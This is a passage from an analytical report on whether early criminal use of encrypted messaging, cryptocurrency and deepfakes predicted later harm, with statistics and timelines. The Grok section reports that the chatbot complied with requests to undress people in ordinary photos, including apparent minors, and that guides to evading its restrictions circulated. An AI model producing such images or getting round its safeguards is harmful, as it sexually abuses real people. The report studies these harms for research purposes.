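Fraudsters later found the same features useful. In Classiscam, a scheme named by the security company Group-IB that began in Russia in 2019, recruits ask a Telegram bot for a fake page imitating a delivery firm or classified advertising site. They send the link to a buyer or seller, who enters their card details, and the organisers share the proceeds. Group-IB estimated that the scheme had taken $64.5 million by 2023. The far larger Huione Guarantee marketplace also operated through Telegram groups and channels. Many such channels are open to anyone, so security companies monitor them.

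These businesses depended on Telegram's size, its automated tools and its reluctance to intervene. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. In September the company said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities criminal suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses, which encryption had never prevented it from supplying. It fulfilled 14 US requests in the first nine months of 2024, and the total for the year was 900.

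### Did encryption leave the police blind?

For about 20 years, official figures contradicted the forecasts about encryption. FBI director Louis Freeh testified that encryption had frustrated 12 intercepts in 1996. In 2015, US judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps, and encryption defeated only 11. State investigators encountered it in seven wiretaps and could read none of them, according to Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). Federal investigators encountered it in six and could not read four, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016).

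The FBI thought these counts were misleading. In The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015), an FBI official named Hess argued that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption do not bother to seek a wiretap. The argument is plausible, but it could explain almost any low count.

The figures then rose steeply. Investigators could not read the encrypted messages in 383 wiretaps in 2020, according to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The US Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives 486 for 2025, or 28 percent of the 1,735 taps authorised that year, up from 0.3 percent in 2015. Prosecutors filed no data on 329 of the taps, so the true share is probably higher. The total number of taps has fallen 58 percent since 2015. Hess's argument may explain part of the fall, but the courts attribute much of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration clearing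 a backlog in 2024.

The warning that encryption would defeat wiretaps has therefore partly come true, about two decades later than the boldest forecast. Telephone companies can still locate a phone that uses an encrypted app, and investigators can often extract messages from one they have seized. Hartel and van Wegberg found no statistically significant difference in conviction rates between cases with PGP phones (93.4 percent), WhatsApp (94.8 percent) and neither (91.9 percent). But police had to work harder in the PGP cases, using special powers such as phone taps in 80 percent of them, compared with 60 percent of the WhatsApp cases.

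Those conviction rates cover only cases that reached court. If police had to drop half their investigations because they could not read the messages, the conviction rate in the other half could still be 93 percent. Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledge that they cannot measure encryption's effect on investigations.

The police have two other strong arguments. They succeeded against EncroChat and Sky ECC because those companies served mainly criminals, and monitoring WhatsApp in the same way would mean spying on a vast number of innocent people. Encryption also stops companies from scanning messages for child abuse images. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 but counted 29.2 million incidents in 2024. Its operator linked part of the fall to end-to-end encryption, which Meta had begun to apply by default on Messenger. Fewer reports may mean that more abuse goes undetected, so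 the fall is not evidence that there is less of it.

Defenders of encryption reply that others could also exploit any access built for the police. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, and some of those officials advised people to use encrypted apps. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025), which reviews the dispute, adds that there is little evidence that compulsory back doors improve investigations. This is a weaker argument, because few countries have tried them on popular apps. In February 2025, after a secret British order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from the UK rather than build a back door. That exposed ordinary customers' backups to legal demands, while a determined criminal could encrypt files with other software.

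European legislators have recently moved towards favouring privacy. In July 2026 the European Parliament agreed to let companies keep voluntarily scanning messages for child abuse material but wanted encrypted communications excluded, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. The resulting interim law runs until April 2028. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have also provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law, and that further talks are scheduled for 8 December.

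### Secrecy and reach

The harm most clearly caused by encryption is lost evidence, which leaves an unknown number of traffickers free and abused children unidentified. The drug trade and the exchange of child abuse images both predate encrypted apps, so only the crimes that police would otherwise have stopped can be attributed to encryption.

Mass fraud and terrorist propaganda depend more on reach than on encryption. Both flourished in Telegram channels without end-to-end encryption, because the organisers wanted as many people as possible to find them. Scammers on WhatsApp benefit from both reach and encryption, since the app gives them access to a billion people and hides their conversations. Meta said it removed 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, which suggests that a company can act against fraud on a large scale without reading people's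 messages.

### The five dates

| Date | Best estimate | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | June 1991 for PGP | Denver Westword | Firm |
| First documented criminal use | By August 1993 | Denver Westword on Steen | Firm as a latest date |
| Routine criminal use | 2008 at the earliest, through specialist phones | UNODC on Phantom Secure's founding | Loose, since the company may not have served criminals at first |
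| Mass public use | April 2016 | Hartel and van Wegberg on WhatsApp | Firm for end-to-end encryption by default |
| Mainstream harm | Not established for encryption itself | US Courts, whose wiretap figures show lost evidence but not the number of victims | Firm that police lose evidence, weak on how much crime results |

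## Deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. Face-swapping puts one person's face on another's body in an existing video. In the original method, one part of a neural network learns to reduce any face to its expression and angle, and two other parts each learn to redraw one person's face from that description. The swap is made by redrawing footage of the first person with the part trained on the second person's face. In voice cloning, a model learns someone's voice from recordings and can then generate speech in that voice with any wording. Image generators, trained on vast numbers of captioned pictures, can make a new picture from a written request without any original footage. Many can also alter an ordinary photograph.

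### From Reddit to DeepNude

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini et al., 2019) traces the word to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who opened a forum of the same name on 2 November 2017. Its members put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic videos. This took some skill at first, but Vice reported that by mid-January 2018 members had built FakeApp, a user-friendly program that did the work for them. Some then used the faces of women they knew, including high school girlfriends. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, 97 days after it opened. The oldest of the four most-viewed deepfake pornography sites in 2019 dates from the same month.

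Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, nearly twice as many as the company had found the previous December. About 96 percent were pornographic. On the five largest sites they analysed, every victim was a woman, and 99 percent worked in entertainment.

The 96 percent figure is good evidence only about openly labelled deepfakes, because it is based on videos found by searching for the word "deepfake" and by visiting sites and channels devoted to them. Somebody who fakes a video to deceive people does not label it as fake, so this method would have missed most successful frauds and political hoaxes.

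Making a convincing video was still slow. One service that Deeptrace found needed 250 photos of the target and two days. DeepNude, an app that went on sale on 23 June 2019, could produce a fake nude in 30 seconds from one photo of a clothed woman. Four days later a journalist exposed it, and the publicity brought so many visitors that the site went offline within 24 hours. Its creators withdrew the app, saying the world was not ready for it, but other people repackaged the software, and two new services offered versions of it from $1 a photo.

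Similar "nudifying" tools then spread. In 2020 Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, reported that users of a Telegram bot had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Graphika, a company that studies social media, counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudifying sites in September 2023. That month, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys they knew were sharing fake nudes of them.

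### Cloned voices and a fake meeting

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company and wired $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, blamed a cloned voice. But nobody released a recording, and a good mimic could also have imitated the chief executive. Ajder and colleagues knew of no concrete evidence that the audio was synthetic in this or the other frauds reported that year.

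The evidence is better for the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. But he then joined a video call with convincing fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million). It had taken criminals almost five years to get from a phone call that may have been faked to a faked meeting that earned about 100 times as much.

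### Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in ordinary photographs. Grok often complied, and the results appeared in public replies. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". About 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

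Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 abuse images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this estimate from a sample. The group counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even a tenth of the estimate would be a lot for one feature in a few weeks.

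Grok's maker, xAI, announced restrictions in January. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly.

In most earlier cases, some offenders adopted a technology well before the public did. Grok had no such interval, because a large company gave the tool to millions of people at once. Hughes and colleagues use the case to distinguish harm that requires specialists to adapt a model from harm that a product makes possible "out of the box". Monitoring illicit forums in December 2025 would have given little warning of the second kind. But xAI already had a warning, because DeepNude had shown six years earlier what people would do with such a tool.

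### What the harm figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet, has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Its totals for 2025 come from *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the count for the first half of 2026, and *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (CADE Project) covers complaints from children themselves.

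Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 young people for a report published in 2025. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 | AI videos that analysts assessed as realistic child sexual abuse |
| IWF | 4,586 in 2025 | AI images that analysts assessed in the same way |
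| Pandey | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 | The IWF's latest count of AI images |
| CADE Project | 420 in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025 | Reports from British children who believed a sexual image of them was fake, whether or not AI was involved |
| South Korean police | 1,202 in 2024, up from 180 in 2023 | Recorded cases of sexual deepfake crime |
| Thorn | 6 percent | Americans aged 13 to 20 who said someone had made a deepfake nude of them |
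| Umbach and colleagues | 2.2 percent | Respondents who said they had been victims of fake intimate imagery |

The IWF counts files rather than children or offenders, and one person with a good model can produce hundreds of files in an afternoon. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look. AI videos made up only about 5 percent of the 63,682 criminal videos it assessed in 2025. Better video software probably explains more of the rise from 13 AI videos to 3,443 than a sudden growth in the number of offenders does.

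The other figures also have weaknesses. South Korean police cases jumped partly because a scandal over Telegram groups in the summer of 2024 encouraged victims to come forward. The surveys miss anyone who does not know a fake of them exists. Still, if Thorn's 6 percent is roughly right, a typical American high school has dozens of victims. Deepfake fraud is harder to measure because the FBI's total for AI-enabled fraud also covers other uses of AI.

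### Two forecasts

In 2018, anyone who looked at how people were using deepfakes would have predicted the sexual humiliation of women. Many journalists and experts were more worried about elections. Samantha Cole, the journalist who had exposed the Reddit forum, told NPR (2018) that politicians were easy targets too, because so many pictures of them were public. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Ajder and colleagues it was "only a matter of time" before someone used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election.

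Some experts did pay attention to the existing victims. The law professor Danielle Citron told Ajder and colleagues that people were using deepfakes as a weapon against women. Ajder complained in Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" while many people forgot about pornography. His own report also gave pornography less space, with three pages on it and six on politics and cybersecurity.

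The worst fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections did not come true. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined uses of AI in campaigns around the world. Half were not intended to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. A crude edit can be enough. In 2019, someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, to make her seem drunk. The edited video received more than 6 million views on one Twitter account.

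CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international panel of researchers who found 215 deceptive election deepfakes in 50 countries in 2024, or about four per country. It also cites Meta's finding that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Both figures exclude fakes that nobody detected, and Meta has an interest in a low number.

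Some attempts were plainly malicious. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news report showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Biden and Connolly both won easily, but the fakes may still have changed some votes.

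AI became much more common in American campaigning in 2026. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 midterm campaign ads with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose this to voters. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times finding that Republican campaigns and their allies produced over 80 percent of the ads. Many showed an opponent beside an unpopular figure from the opponent's own party.

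*Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that no federal rule governed these ads and that their effect on voters was still unknown in late October. The forecasters were right that political fakes would come, but the main producers in 2026 were established campaigns that bought airtime lawfully. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers one reason why outright hoaxes were scarce. Deception could bring lawsuits or damage reputations, so influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote someone.

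The forecast based on early use has been more accurate. Sexual abuse remains the best-documented harm from deepfakes, and girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI images that the IWF assessed in 2025. Early use was a poorer guide to which women would be victims. Reddit posts about former girlfriends, which suggested that the victims would be classmates and colleagues, were more informative than Deeptrace's count, which suggested actresses and singers.

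There was little early evidence of deepfakes being used to make child sexual abuse imagery, and Deeptrace's report does not discuss such imagery. The older history was a better guide, because offenders who sought this material had already adopted bulletin boards and Tor. That gave good reason to expect them to use image generators once the technology worked.

Neither forecast focused on the risk that people would dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Around New Year 2019, Gabon's government released a video of its ailing president, Ali Bongo, and many people called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited his odd appearance. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation in the video. The IWF reports that some offenders now defend themselves by claiming that real evidence of child abuse is AI-generated.

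### Misuse before it is a crime

Many of the first deepfake makers were hobbyists, and their videos were not clearly illegal. In early 2018, when Reddit's deepfake forum had more than 15,000 subscribers, The Week asked in the subheading of *AI-generated fake celebrity porn takes over Reddit* whether the videos were legal. After Reddit's ban, one user quoted in DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* asked what the problem was if the videos were clearly fake. Victims could sometimes sue for defamation or report harassment, but few places had a law suited to deepfakes.

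Images of children were the exception, because Britain had banned realistic fake abuse images of them in 1994 and US federal law had covered altered pictures of identifiable children since 1996. Making a fake image with the same software could therefore be a serious crime or lawful, depending on the age of the person shown.

The phrase "criminal early adoption" fits deepfakes awkwardly. If "criminal" means illegal at the time, most early deepfake makers do not qualify, and an analyst who watched only illicit forums would have missed the most useful signal, which was on one of the world's most popular websites. If the word also covers acts that later became crimes, the claim is partly circular, because legislators outlawed sexual deepfakes largely in response to what the early users did. Software piracy on bulletin boards raises the same difficulty.

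It is better to watch for harmful uses, whether or not they are legal. The drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as harmful without a statute to rely on. Some early hobbyists put Nicolas Cage's face into films he had never appeared in, so an observer who treated every face-swap as a warning would have raised many false alarms.

Lawmakers were slow to respond. Even Virginia, which acted quickly, did not make it a crime to share fake nudes maliciously until July 2019, 20 months after the Reddit forum opened. California passed laws against pornographic and political deepfakes that October. England and Wales made sharing sexual deepfakes an offence in January 2024, more than six years after the forum opened.

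President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, seven and a half years after the forum opened. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to comply with the removal rule, so it was not yet in force when Grok's images spread. Many of those images probably fell outside the Act anyway, because they showed people in underwear or swimwear and the Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct.

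Enforcement adds to the delay after a law is passed. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In October, it narrowed the case to illegal content and had still made no finding on that, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the law did not cover it.

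The EU's ban on nudifying tools took effect in December 2026, more than seven years after DeepNude. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed it. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but X didn't mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Her point about enforcement is good, but the ban also covers small nudifying apps, which were never subject to those rules for very large platforms.

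### The five dates

The second and third rows include misuse that was not yet a crime everywhere. Based on these dates, easy tools for abuse were available almost six years before mass public use and about five years before the harm appeared clearly in police figures.

| Date | Best estimate | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | January 2018, when FakeApp appeared | Vice | Firm for face-swapping; voice cloning and image generation came later |
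| First documented criminal use | November 2017 for sexual misuse, March 2019 for fraud | Ajder and colleagues | Firm for the misuse, weak for the fraud because nobody proved the voice was synthetic |
| Routine criminal use | June 2019, when DeepNude went on sale | Ajder and colleagues | Firm for the tool, though using it was legal in most places |
| Mass public use | April 2025 | OpenAI, which said 130 million people had used ChatGPT's new image generator in about a week | Fair, since most of them made harmless pictures |
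| Mainstream harm | 2024 | South Korean police figures for sexual deepfakes | Firm for South Korea, looser elsewhere |

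## Whether early criminal use predicted later harm

The second premise of the argument is that early criminal uses predict later mainstream harms. A fair test has to match each early crime with a later harm of the same kind. Drug sales in bitcoin became routine in 2011 and ransomware caused mainstream harm in 2017, but selling drugs and extorting hospitals are different crimes, so the six-year gap is not a valid measure of lead time.

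### The dates side by side

The technologies appear here in order of release. The last row measures the time from a usable signal to mainstream harm for one crime.

| | Bulletin boards | Encrypted messaging | Tor | Cryptocurrency | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public availability | February 1978 | June 1991 | September 2002 | January 2009 | January 2018 |
| First documented criminal use | 1980 | By August 1993 | September 2006 | February 2011 | November 2017 |
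| Routine criminal use | By 1985 | 2008 at the earliest | July 2008 | 2011 | June 2019 |
| Mass public use | 1994 at the earliest | April 2016 | Not reached | 2021 | April 2025 |
| Mainstream harm | After 1998 | Not established | By 2020, in Russia | 2017 | 2024 |
| Lag from release to first crime | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years | Misuse began 2 months before release |
| Lag from release to routine crime | Up to 7 years | About 17 years or more | 6 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
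| Lag from routine crime to mass public use | 9 years or more | Up to 8 years | No end date | 10 years | 6 years |
| Warning period | 13 years or more (child exploitation) | No end date | Up to 9 years (drugs) | 2 years (ransomware) | 5 years (sexual deepfakes) |

The release dates are certain, and IEEE-USA gives the exact day for the first bulletin board, 16 February. The first crimes may have happened earlier than the dates given, but not later. The date for mass public use of bulletin boards is the least certain, because the Computer History Museum says only that millions of people used more than 100,000 boards over two decades.

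The warning periods depend heavily on what counts as a signal. The 13 years for child exploitation start in 1985, when the Senate held its hearings. That September, a Chicago police officer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Game Helps Pedophiles Woo Children for Sex* that large groups of abusers were in daily contact by computer, and police in other cities reported similar evidence. If the signal is instead a service selling abuse images, the count starts in 1993 with the Danish bulletin board, and the minimum warning falls from 13 years to five. According to Time, the board charged members about $80 a year, and US Customs called it the first ring of its kind that anyone had broken.

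New technologies seem to be reaching routine criminal use faster. For the four released since 1991, the lag fell from about 17 years to 6, then 2, then 1.5. Some of this speedup is probably real, because a packaged tool can now reach everyone with a phone in a day. But four cases can't establish a trend, and bulletin boards, the oldest technology, had a lag of at most seven years. The lag to the first crime shows no trend until deepfakes, and the deepfake figure counts misuse that was mostly legal. For deepfake fraud, the lag was 14 months.

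Better records can also make criminal adoption appear to speed up. Reddit posts and bitcoin payments carry dates, but most boards disappeared along with their owners' computers, so the first crimes on them may be older than anyone knows. Similarly, when an agency starts counting harm late, the harm seems to begin later than it did, and the warning period looks longer than it was. The IWF started monitoring AI imagery only in early 2023. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first in 25 years with a section on AI, which counted 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

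### Scoring the cases

An early crime might be a sign that harm is coming, but not of what kind or how much. These scores are judgements made with hindsight, and a reasonable person could grade several of them one step higher or lower.

| Technology | That harm would come | What kind | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin boards | Yes. Card fraud, extremist organising and child exploitation all grew on later networks. | Partly. Phone-code theft, probably the most common crime, faded. | No. Nobody had counted the offenders or the victims. |
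| Encrypted messaging | Partly. Police lost evidence, but nobody knows how much crime resulted. | Yes. Offenders used it to hide evidence from the start. | No. A few early cases led to forecasts that were decades too soon. |
| Tor | Partly. Drug markets reached a mass public only in Russia. | Yes. Drugs and abuse images remained major uses. | No. Silk Road's growth suggested a larger trade than ever developed. |
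| Cryptocurrency | Yes. Extortion and fraud reached people who had never owned any. | Partly. An early Ponzi scheme and early thefts were good clues, but drug sales were not. | No. The early sums were tiny. |
| Deepfakes | Yes. Police figures and surveys now record many victims. | Yes. Most were women and girls, as on Reddit. | No. Counts of celebrity videos said nothing about schools. |

Early criminal use was worst at predicting the scale of later harm. It would have led people to underestimate cryptocurrency crime and overestimate Tor's role in the drug trade. In 2025 Americans reported losing more than $11.3 billion in cases involving cryptocurrency, over half of all losses reported to the FBI, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). That is more than 200 times the value of all the bitcoins in existence at the end of 2011. On Tor, Silk Road's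 sales rose about sevenfold in a year, but darknet markets still handle only a few percent of the drug trade.

### Cases picked for their fame

The scores in the first column are good partly because of how the cases were chosen. People study bulletin boards, Tor, cryptocurrency, encrypted phones and deepfakes because criminals used them and they later became important. A search for early crimes alone would have found some that didn't lead to later harm, and a search for later harms alone would have found some that no criminal started.

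Both kinds exist:

| | Large later harm | Little later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early criminal use or alarm | Bulletin boards, cryptocurrency, deepfakes | Laundering through games, terrorist messages hidden in pictures, printed guns until about 2020 |
| No notable criminal pioneers | Commercial spam, online harassment, texting while driving | Most other products |

Tor and encrypted messaging fall somewhere between the two columns.

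### Alarms that led to little

In 2007 the security company Symantec predicted that money laundering would become a problem in virtual worlds within 6 to 24 months. Players of online games can often buy virtual money with a card and pass it to a player abroad, who sells it for cash. Symantec suggested that a gang could open several thousand accounts and hide its money among millions of small trades. The International Chamber of Commerce repeated the warning in *Virtual money laundering threat identified* (2007), though its spokesman did not think the crime was common yet. Seven months later, Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) noted repeated allegations of laundering and terrorism in Second Life, a popular virtual world, but said they came without "the slightest shred of evidence".

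For a 2013 report, the cybercrime analyst Jean-Loup Richet found messages on hacker forums about laundering money through online games. But he later said in PC Gamer's *How microtransactions and in-game currencies can be used to launder money* that it was "not a common behavior". In 2019 Anton Moiseienko and Kayla Izenman of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, wrote in *Gaming the System* that they knew of no confirmed case of a scheme like those on the forums. They could document more ordinary crimes, in which thieves bought game currency with stolen cards and resold it, or broke into players' accounts and sold their possessions.

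Rousselle and Lamphere-Englund (2026) still warn in *Gaming the system* that launderers "increasingly test" these platforms and that violent extremists "tend to probe early and scale later". But they also report that extremists' experiments with collectible crypto tokens have not come to anything. Some laundering has probably gone unnoticed because it leaves no victim to complain, but if it had become a mainstream harm, it should still have led to a good number of court cases in 18 years.

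Early in 2001, newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages inside ordinary pictures on the web, a technique called steganography. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) examined two million images from eBay auctions and found no hidden messages. But eBay was only one site, and the software tried to guess the passwords of suspicious images, so it could have missed a message with a strong password. The FBI caught Russian spies using steganography in 2010, but there is little sign that it ever became common among terrorists.

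Recorded criminal use of 3D-printed guns was low at first and grew over the following decade, so the early alarm could easily have been dismissed too soon. *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022* counts one arrest worldwide in 2013, of a British man whom police suspected of printing a gun, and 108 in the first half of 2023. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports figures that the campaign group Everytown obtained from police in 20 American cities, where officers recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Printed guns are still a small share of all crime guns. Their use has grown fastest where gun laws are strictest, which fits the expectation that offenders turn to a new tool when they have trouble getting the old one.

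### Harms that ordinary people started

Businesses invented spam, and fraudsters adopted it later. In 1978 a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation emailed an advertisement to about 400 users of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1994 two immigration lawyers in Arizona advertised their services on thousands of online discussion groups. By the mid-2000s, most of the world's email was spam, and fraudsters sent a lot of it.

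Online harassment also began among ordinary users. Warren and Palmer (2010), in *Crime risks of three-dimensional virtual environments*, trace the debate about harm in virtual worlds to 1993, when a journalist described how a character called Mr Bungle had sexually assaulted another player's character in a text-only game. They call any link between this and a real crime "highly debatable". The incident was a good early warning of online harassment, but it came from a game and not from the criminal world. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 41 percent of American adults said they had experienced online harassment.

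Texting while driving is a third example. According to US road safety figures, drivers distracted by phones cause hundreds of deaths a year, and drivers did not learn this behavior from criminals.

These examples show that early criminal use can lead people to overestimate or underestimate later harm, but they don't show how often this happens, because they too were chosen to make a point. Measuring that would require a list of new technologies made before anyone knew which would matter.

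### Cheapness, anonymity and reach

Early crime and later harm may go together because both have the same causes. If a technology is cheap, hides its users and reaches millions of people, it will attract offenders early and everybody else later. Someone who already knew about those features might then learn nothing from the crimes. In the notation of probability:

P(harm | features and early crime) = P(harm | features)

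The left side is the chance of later harm given both the features and early crime, and the right side is the chance given the features alone.

*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. Hammocks and colleagues argue that completely new types of crime are very rare, and that new methods appear when circumstances or tools change the risk, effort or reward of an old crime. British car thieves, for example, used to fish for keys through letterboxes with a hook on a pole. Once cars had keyless entry, thieves could use a device to relay the key's radio signal to the car. An engineer who knew how keyless entry worked could have predicted this method without watching any thieves. But Hammocks and colleagues illustrate their theory with past crimes and don't test it on new ones. They also accept that offenders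 may never exploit some opportunities, so a list of features will also produce false alarms.

A better test is to compare technologies that had similar features but different early crimes. Game money in 2007 and bitcoin in 2011 were both cheap, crossed borders easily and let people trade under invented names. A forecaster who knew only these features would have expected criminals to use both on a large scale. Early criminal use distinguished them, because bitcoin soon had a working drug market while game money had little beyond forum talk and stolen cards.

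A defender of the common-cause explanation could reply that the list of features was too short. It left out that a game company can close a suspicious account, which nobody can do with bitcoin, and that game economies were small. According to RUSI, Second Life's owner put its users' total transactions over ten years at $3.2 billion, or about $320 million a year. That is less than a quarter of Liberty Reserve's alleged yearly turnover. This is a good reply, but people often find out which features matter by watching what criminals do and don't use.

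Deepfakes are the best case for watching early use. Cheap, realistic fakes are useful for fraud, election hoaxes and sexual abuse, so the technology's features gave little reason to expect one more than the others, but the first users' behavior showed which to expect. Spam and harassment were predictable without evidence of early criminal use, because cheap messages with wide reach were enough to produce them. A technology's features also seem to be a better guide to when harm will occur. Some enthusiasts lost money on cryptocurrency early, but fraud against the general public had to wait until ordinary people could buy coins easily. On this evidence, early crime adds most to a forecast when a technology could do several kinds of harm and the forecaster wants to know which to prepare for.

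### What 31 experts predicted

Asking experts is another way to forecast crime. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London gathered 31 people to consider how criminals might use AI over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, 10 came from the police, defence and government, and 7 came from companies. The university announced the results in *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

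The delegates worked in groups of four to six. They wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on a grid whose seven columns had room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, so they could give few crimes an extreme rating. Each group filled in one grid for harm, one for criminal profit, one for how achievable the crime was, and one for "defeatability", which confusingly meant how hard the crime would be to stop. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores, put the four ratings on a common scale and combined them:

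severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

A crime's severity is the smaller of two sums, achievability plus defeatability and harm plus profit, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and damaging. For example, a crime that scores 1.2 for achievability, 0.8 for defeatability, −0.5 for harm and 0.1 for profit has sums of 2.0 and −0.4. Its severity is therefore −0.4, which is below average even though the crime is easy.

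Fake audio and video ranked first. The five other crimes in the top band were driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Cyberattacks that use machine learning were in the middle band, along with military robots and attack drones. The bottom band included burglar robots, AI-assisted stalking and forged art or music.

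By December 2026, four of the top six forecasts had come true in some form. The delegates had imagined criminals using fake voices over the phone, and the first reported case came a month after they met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though data on how common it is remain limited. It found that people were using AI to manipulate opinion, but not yet widely. There is no public record of a terrorist using a driverless car as a weapon, or of an attack on AI systems causing the power cuts and gridlock the delegates feared. The forecasts cover the 15 years to 2034, so these two could still come true.

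The experts probably ranked cyberattacks too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals and state-backed hackers are actively using general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence that AI helps ordinary offenders is weaker. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) describes 20,088 tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on 14 language models. The models gave only limited help to users who did not try advanced ways around the safeguards. The tests measured how useful the models' information was and did not cover what an AI agent could do by itself.

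The delegates' worst mistake was to omit from their list the making of sexual images of real people or of children, even though Reddit had closed its deepfake forum a year before the workshop. The first deepfake users were a better guide to this harm than the delegates were. The IWF found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The delegates tended to give low ratings to crimes against individuals. They rated the harm from stalking as low, for example, because they thought it could not be done on a large scale. But with a cheap enough tool, thousands of people can each harm someone they know.

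Expert forecasts also overlap with observations of early crime, because experts know about existing crimes. In a similar exercise, reported in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*, participants named five crimes that offenders were already committing: fake wallets, schemes to inflate a coin's price and then sell, investment scams, ransomware, and malware that mines coins on a victim's computer. They rated each from 1 to 7 for harm, profit, feasibility and defeatability, and recorded how certain they were.

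## What monitoring forums and markets has predicted

Early criminal adoption is a useful signal only if someone can see it (the third premise), and see it early and clearly enough to act (the fourth). Outside AI, researchers have tested both premises mainly by trying to predict cyberattacks from posts on illicit forums.

### From a post to a warning

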